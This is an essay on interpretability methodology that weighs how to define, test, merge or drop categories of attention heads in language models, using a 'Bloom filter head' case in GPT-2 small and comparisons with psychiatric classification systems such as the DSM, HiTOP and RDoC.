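The researchers plotted this value throughout training for each head of a two-layer model and clustered the curves with k-means. The clusters matched the types they had assigned by behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens. The match is encouraging because the curves didn't use the behavioural labels. But the model has few heads, and the method assumes that the weights have settled at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the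 middle of training. The curves also reflect function as well as origin, since heads that do the same thing at each stage will probably need similar amounts of information. This may be why the clusters match the types.

Biologists give shared origin more weight than appearance because it predicts so much else. The crocodile's kinship with birds, for example, helps predict features of its anatomy that nobody has examined yet. A head's history would deserve the same weight if it predicted things that the head's current scores don't. To test this, researchers could compare FV heads that began as induction heads with FV heads that didn't but have similar current scores. If removing the heads that began as induction heads did more harm to verbatim copying, then history would predict an effect that the scores don't.

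The analogy with descent is also loose, because heads don't reproduce. When an induction head becomes an FV head, a single head changes during training, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Origin can also be too broad a criterion. In the two-layer model, the previous-token, current-token and induction heads had all helped to predict simple multigrams earlier in training, so classifying heads by their early function would group these three types with the multigram heads.

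Someone who wants to compress or edit a finished model should classify heads first by their present function, because two FV heads with the same effects need the same treatment, whatever they did at step 1,000 of training. Outsiders also often can't classify heads by their history, because developers release only the final weights. History is more useful as a second label and for making predictions about heads whose present scores are ambiguous.

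## Deciding whether to keep, split, merge or drop a category

Few categories pass every test or fail every test, so a researcher has more choices than keeping the label or dropping it.

| Decision | Results that support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Independent labelling picks out the same components, and membership predicts results that didn't go into the definition, in more than one model | Induction heads, as heads that match prefixes and copy |
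| Narrow | The predictions hold for some tasks, inputs or models and fail for others | Induction heads as the source of few-shot learning, which failed in larger models |
| Split | Members form groups with different effects under intervention | Token and concept induction heads |
| Merge | Two labels admit mostly the same components, and neither predicts anything that the other doesn't | Negative name mover heads and heads that do the opposite of induction, which copy suppression explains together |
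| Replace with scores | Labels change with the cut-off, the null model shows any gap that the real data show, and effects grow gradually with the score | Induction and function vector (FV) scores in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied |
| Drop | No definition gives repeatable labels, or the effect disappears under a proper control | The clock-time head in Quirke's study, as a carrier of the instruction to add |

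Repeatability comes first, because nobody can interpret an ablation of "the retrieval heads" if each attempt at labelling gives a different list. If a test is too weak to detect a real category, it supports none of the six decisions, and the category should stay provisional. A category may also need two decisions at once, such as merging most of it into an older category and keeping a score for the rest.

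### The case of the Bloom filter heads

Balogh proposed the category "Bloom filter heads" for heads that detect whether a token has already appeared in the text. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, lets a computer remember a set of items in very little memory. It starts as a row of $m$ zeros. To add an item, the computer uses $k$ formulas that each turn the item into a position in the row, and it changes those positions to ones. To check an item later, it looks up the same positions. If any of them is still zero, the item was never added. If they are all ones, the item was probably added, but other items may have filled those positions by coincidence. After $n$ items, the chance of such a false positive is about

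$$p \approx \left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

An overfull filter therefore gives a false positive for almost everything.

To find heads like this in GPT-2 small, Balogh wrote 100 sentences with a repeated word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine." A head's selectivity is its average attention from the repeated word to the first occurrence, divided by its average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Four heads, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0), L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0, had a selectivity of 51 to 146, and the next highest had 2.7. Any cut-off between 3 and 50 would have selected the same four, which is the kind of gap Kendell and Jablensky wanted around a diagnosis. A copy of the model with random weights had no such heads.

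Balogh then tested whether false positives increase as the context fills up, counting a false positive whenever a head put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier tokens while processing a new one. In the first version, sequences with more unique tokens were also longer, so Balogh repeated the experiment with the length fixed at 200 tokens.

| Unique tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
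| 5 | 1.3% | 0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 gave false positives at every load, so Balogh reclassified it as a "prefix-attention head" that attends to earlier text in general. That left three heads in the original category.

The name "Bloom filter" fits at most one of the three heads. L0H1 and L0H5 are far more accurate than a filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension of the head, which would give about 94% false positives at 180 tokens. L1H11 does follow the Bloom filter formula, with an $R^2$ of 1.0, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the five measurements were 100%. That leaves two informative points to fit two unknowns, the number of hash functions ($k$) and the number of bits ($m$). The best-fitting $k$ was 0.86, but a real filter needs a whole number of hash functions.

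Fixing the length may not have removed the confound either. The number of positions that counted as earlier tokens still rose with the number of unique tokens, and padding filled the rest. If the padding came before the new token, a head that spread its attention evenly over all 200 positions, without testing for anything, would put 2.5% of its attention on 5 earlier tokens and 25% on 50. Its false positive rate would then rise from 0% to 100%. This may partly explain L1H11's curve.

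### Whether the heads needed a new name

Wang and colleagues labelled L0H1 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads in 2022. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored the heads again in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* and changed one member of the category.

| Head | Wang and colleagues | Yamagiwa and colleagues | Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token head | Duplicate-token head | Bloom filter head, ranked 2nd as a duplicate-token head |
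| L0H5 | Not in the circuit | Duplicate-token head, with the highest score | Bloom filter head, ranked 1st |
| L0H10 | "Fuzzy" duplicate-token head | Removed from the category | Not a candidate |
| L1H11 | Not in the circuit | Not a duplicate-token head | Bloom filter head, ranked 4th |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token head | Duplicate-token head | Prefix-attention head, ranked 50th |

All three surviving Bloom filter heads rank among the top four duplicate-token heads on Balogh's own list. Three heads picked at random from 144 would all land in the top four about once in 120,000 tries. The overlap is unsurprising because both categories depend on how much a head attends from a repeated token to its earlier copy.

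Balogh acknowledges that the heads were already known but argues that the new category is more general, because Wang and colleagues found theirs in a task about repeated names. The three heads scored 0.70 on an index of how well they respond to other repeated tokens, compared with 0.49 for the other heads in the top 15 of the duplicate-token ranking. But the three are the strongest duplicate-token heads, so one would expect them to generalise better than weaker ones. Wang and colleagues had also tested L0H1 and L3H0 on repeated random tokens, where both were among the top three heads in the model. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also found L0H1 in another task and suggested that it probably recognises repeated patterns in general.

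Another argument for the new category, that it doesn't overlap with two others, is weak. Balogh counted 3 Bloom filter heads, 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads, with none in common, and called this taxonomic independence. Sets of those sizes chosen at random would have no heads in common about one time in seven, and the Bloom filter heads alone would avoid the other 27 more than half the time. The three types are also mostly in different layers. The Bloom filter heads are all in layers 0 and 1, and the other two types start at layer 2, so given those layers, the new category could not overlap with either.

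The heads' layers are better evidence than the lack of overlap. Three heads picked at random would all fall in the first two layers only about once in 240 tries. Their early position also fits a simple mechanism, since a head can compare two tokens directly in the first layer, whereas an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. But this only shows that these heads differ from previous-token and induction heads. Whether they need a new name depends on how they differ from duplicate-token heads, with which they overlap almost completely.

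The new name could still be justified if it helped researchers predict something new about its members. The most natural prediction is that removing the heads should do more harm on text with repetition. Balogh mean-ablated the four original candidates and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose more on sentences without a repeated word (13.0%) than on sentences with one (9.3%). Zero ablation gave the expected pattern, with a rise of 14.3% on repeated words and almost no change otherwise, but Balogh considers this method less reliable. The heads evidently do other work too, since Kissane and colleagues found that the six features most associated with L0H1 were all variants of the word "of".

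### Reclassifying L3H0

Balogh's ranking of L3H0 conflicts with three other results. Wang and colleagues placed it in the top three on repeated random tokens, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept it in the category, and Kissane and colleagues identified it as a duplicate-token head based on eight of its top ten features.

Basso (2021), in *From measurement to classificatory practice*, argues that when two ways of classifying disagree, researchers can improve a classification without knowing the true categories. They do this by working out whether the disagreement comes from an error they can correct or from instruments that measure different things. Early thermometers, for example, gave different readings because their glass expanded at different rates, and the readings agreed once scientists corrected for this.

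The false-positive test for L3H0 seems likely to contain an error. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite several studies of heads that put excessive attention on the first token of a text. If the test counted the first token as one of the earlier tokens, a head that attended to it whenever there was no match would give 100% false positives, however selective it was. Balogh's comparison heads support this explanation. L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 also gave 100% false positives at every load, even though all three are known for attending to one particular token. L5H5 and L6H9 are the main induction heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, and L7H10 also scores highly for induction.

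L3H0's selectivity doesn't fit the new label either. A head that attended to all earlier words equally would have a selectivity of about 1, but L3H0's was 51. When Balogh replaced the repeated word with less and less similar words, L3H0's false-positive rate fell from 59% to zero, much as it did for the other three heads.

A fair test would run both scoring methods on the same sequences and count only attention to matching tokens, leaving out the first position. If L3H0 moves back into the top few heads, the reclassification was a mistake. If it stays ranked near 50th, the two methods probably measure different things.

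By the decision table, the Bloom filter category should merge into the duplicate-token heads. The two labels apply to mostly the same heads, and the one prediction specific to a Bloom filter holds for one head, on a doubtful test. L3H0 should stay in the merged category until somebody repeats the test. The differences in precision between the heads add to what Wang and colleagues found, but they are better recorded as scores, because splitting accurate heads from ones that saturate would make two categories out of three heads.

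A test of the mechanism could reverse this verdict. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they still wanted to examine the weights that compare tokens, to see whether these heads detect matches directly. Balogh didn't test this either. If the weights store many tokens in one shared set of positions, the name would be justified.

### Replacing the DSM

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether to revise or replace the DSM's categories. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) replaces them with scores on dimensions. Its developers find these dimensions by applying factor analysis to symptom data, then arrange them from broad to narrow. A patient diagnosed with both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder under the DSM would instead score highly on a broad "internalizing" dimension and have further scores on narrower ones, so there is no need to decide whether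 the patient has one disorder or two.

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health launched in 2009, start from biology. Under RDoC, researchers study functions such as reward learning across the range from normal to abnormal. A function qualifies only if there is evidence that a neural circuit or another biological system helps carry it out. The framework is meant to inform a future classification and doesn't yet provide one.

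It is hard to say which system is best, because each has its own idea of what would make it valid. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry’s New Validity Crisis*, calls this the problem of disparate validation and compares four approaches:

| Approach | What it classifies | Main standard of validity |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | Syndromes | Predicting the course of an illness and the response to treatment |
| HiTOP | Dimensions that underlie many symptoms | Accounting for the correlations between symptoms |
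| Network approach | Systems of symptoms that cause one another | Surviving tests of a theory about those causes |
| RDoC | Functions of the brain and mind | Links to biology |

The DSM's lack of biological markers nearly disqualifies it by RDoC's standard, but by the DSM's own standard, a diagnosis can make up for that lack by predicting how patients will fare. In 2021, the psychologist Gerald Haeffel and colleagues argued that HiTOP was not valid, partly because nothing could falsify it. Its supporters replied that they do test hypotheses, by checking how well those hypotheses fit the data. Zautra points out that neither side explained what it meant by validity, so the exchange could not settle which system was more valid.

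Combining the systems is also difficult. Some researchers have proposed using RDoC to find the biology behind HiTOP's dimensions. But a HiTOP construct is a factor extracted from test data, while an RDoC construct is a process selected by experts, so the two groups are studying different things even when they use the same word.

Zautra concludes that psychiatry should give up on a single concept of validity, let each approach develop its own, and have them criticise one another. This may concede too much, because two systems with different theories can still be used to predict the same event, such as which patients will be back in hospital within a year. Zautra partly accepts this, and recommends shared standards of usefulness for comparing them provisionally. HiTOP and RDoC have both returned to some of the evidence that Robins and Guze proposed, including prognosis and response to treatment,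 so there is already some common ground.

### Keeping a category because it is useful

The philosopher Miriam Solomon has made the fullest case for giving weight to usefulness. As Aftab explains in *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, the DSM's committee recognises 11 kinds of evidence for a diagnosis, but nobody has a defensible method for weighing them when they conflict. The committee gives some kinds high priority and has published no reason for doing so. Solomon proposes giving explicit weight to reliability, clinical usefulness and the avoidance of harm. She calls the relevant considerations "utilitators" and includes the traditional evidence among them, because a diagnosis is useful if it predicts the course of an illness. She also wants the profession to record its reasons for each decision so that it can revise the decision later.

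Researchers who openly count usefulness when judging a category still have to weigh different kinds of usefulness against each other. Solomon acknowledges that there are several kinds, some of them independent. For example, a category that helps with insurance claims may hinder research.

Fried treats disorders as clusters without sharp edges, of the kind Boyd described. People have to impose diagnoses on these clusters, and those who treat patients may need different categories from those who study causes, so Fried favors having several classifications. Biologists already use several definitions of a species, since one that suits animals often can't be applied to fossils or bacteria. Fried's account explains why patients with the same diagnosis differ so much and why so many patients have several diagnoses. However, a theory that expects messy clusters would be hard to refute unless the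 data showed perfectly separate disorders.

Fried also warns against reifying diagnoses, or treating them as things that cause the symptoms they describe. A diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder doesn't make a person sleep badly, just as the name "giraffe" doesn't give an animal a long neck.

In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, Ronald Pies and Ruffalo concede that many diagnoses have poor reliability and that most lack specific biological markers. Without claiming that diagnoses are natural kinds, they argue that schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some others are practical kinds, in Zachar's sense, which point to real conditions whose causes are still unknown. Diagnoses of schizophrenia predicted patients' outcomes 13 years later. Nobody accuses neurologists of circular reasoning for diagnosing migraine without a laboratory test.

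Pies and Ruffalo add that saying a patient is tired because of depression and not a virus is informative. This partly answers the objection that diagnoses explain nothing. The statement rules out one cause and suggests what else to expect, but it doesn't explain how depression makes people tired. Saying "the model repeated the phrase because of its induction heads" could be informative in the same way, if someone had removed the heads and seen the repetition stop.

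Post-traumatic stress disorder is an example of a category that was useful before it was fully validated. Doctors first spoke of "post-Vietnam syndrome", then noticed that nightmares, flashbacks and emotional numbness tended to occur together, and the DSM recognised the disorder in 1980. Evidence about family risk and genetic predisposition came later. If researchers had needed this evidence before they could use the name, they might never have done the research that produced it. It is therefore reasonable to keep a promising category of attention heads provisionally, as long as researchers keep testing it and do not let it limit what they look for.

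Usefulness is easier to measure in a neural network than in a clinic. If someone wants to keep the category "retrieval head" because it helps compress a model's memory, they can use the category to compress the memory and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They should compare that loss with the loss from compression based on the raw retrieval scores, and with the loss from a method that ignores retrieval. If the raw scores work just as well, the category adds nothing for that purpose.

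Balogh also suggests using the Bloom filter heads to detect hallucinations. If a head attends to an earlier position as though a token had appeared there when it hadn't, this might indicate a hallucination. Nobody has tested the idea, and the false-positive results are not encouraging. L1H11 would flag 97% of new tokens after only 20 unique ones, although a new word is usually not a hallucination, and L0H5 would flag almost none.

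### Attention and causal effect as rival standards

Interpretability researchers also differ in how they validate category membership. Some put a head in a category because of where it attends, and others because of what happens when they intervene on it. These tests can give the same category different members, as with L0H5 and L0H10.

Wang and colleagues identified L0H10 as one of the heads that affected the model's choice of name. When they removed all three duplicate-token heads from their circuit, its preference for the right name fell to 0.60 logits. Restoring L0H10 alone raised it to 1.66, compared with 1.05 for L3H0 and 1.90 for L0H1. By this causal standard, L0H10 is a more important member than L3H0. But L0H10 did not stand out on repeated random tokens. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name.

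Yamagiwa and colleagues used the attention score, so they removed L0H10 and added L0H5, which scored highest. L0H5 isn't in the circuit, presumably because it had little effect on that task. Each group included a head that is wrong by the other group's standard.

A similar problem affects comparisons between categories. Researchers identify FV heads with a causal test and induction heads mostly by their attention, so FV heads start with an advantage when the two are compared by ablation. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by testing on separate tasks, but FV heads are still more likely to matter for few-shot accuracy because they were selected using a closely related measure.

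Researchers who disagree about how to classify heads can easily apply every standard to every head, which psychiatrists can rarely do with their own categories. For the duplicate-token heads, they could publish the attention score and causal effect of all 144 heads, on names and on other repeated words. They could then test which list better predicts a result that neither side used for selection, such as which heads the model needs to avoid repeating itself in a long story. If the attention list predicted this better, that would be a reason to prefer it for that purpose. If each list predicted different things, "duplicate-token head" should be split into a category for attention and one for causal role, with names that make the difference clear.

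### What to report about a new category

A paper that proposes a new type of head, neuron or feature should contain at least the following:

1. The claim, in a form that a stated result would count against, and the models and kinds of text it covers.
2. The code, the prompts and the cut-off, along with how many components would qualify at half and at double that cut-off.
3. The scores of every component in the model, including those that didn't qualify, so that others can look for a gap or try a different cut-off.
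4. The new members' scores on the most similar existing categories, and the overlap expected by chance, both across the model and within layers. For the Bloom filter heads, the comparison with duplicate-token heads belonged beside the one with induction heads.
5. Agreement between labels from separate samples of text, corrected for chance.
6. A comparison with data that have no groups but are otherwise similar, and the smallest group that the test could have detected.
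7. The effect of intervening on the members, on tasks that should suffer and on tasks that shouldn't, with more than one kind of ablation.
8. The results of the same controls in other models and training runs. Balogh found 27 candidates in GPT-2 large, but they came from the original criteria, which L3H0 had also passed.
9. Candidates that failed a later test, and the reason. Balogh did this for L3H0, which made it possible to question the decision.
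10. The software and hardware, with a check on a second system. Balogh discovered that a standard interpretability library could give wrong outputs without warning on the graphics processor of an Apple computer. On the task of naming who received the drink, the model's preference for the right name came out as −0.99 instead of 3.36.
11. A name that describes the test the components passed, a list of earlier names for the same components, and the result that would lead the researchers to withdraw it.
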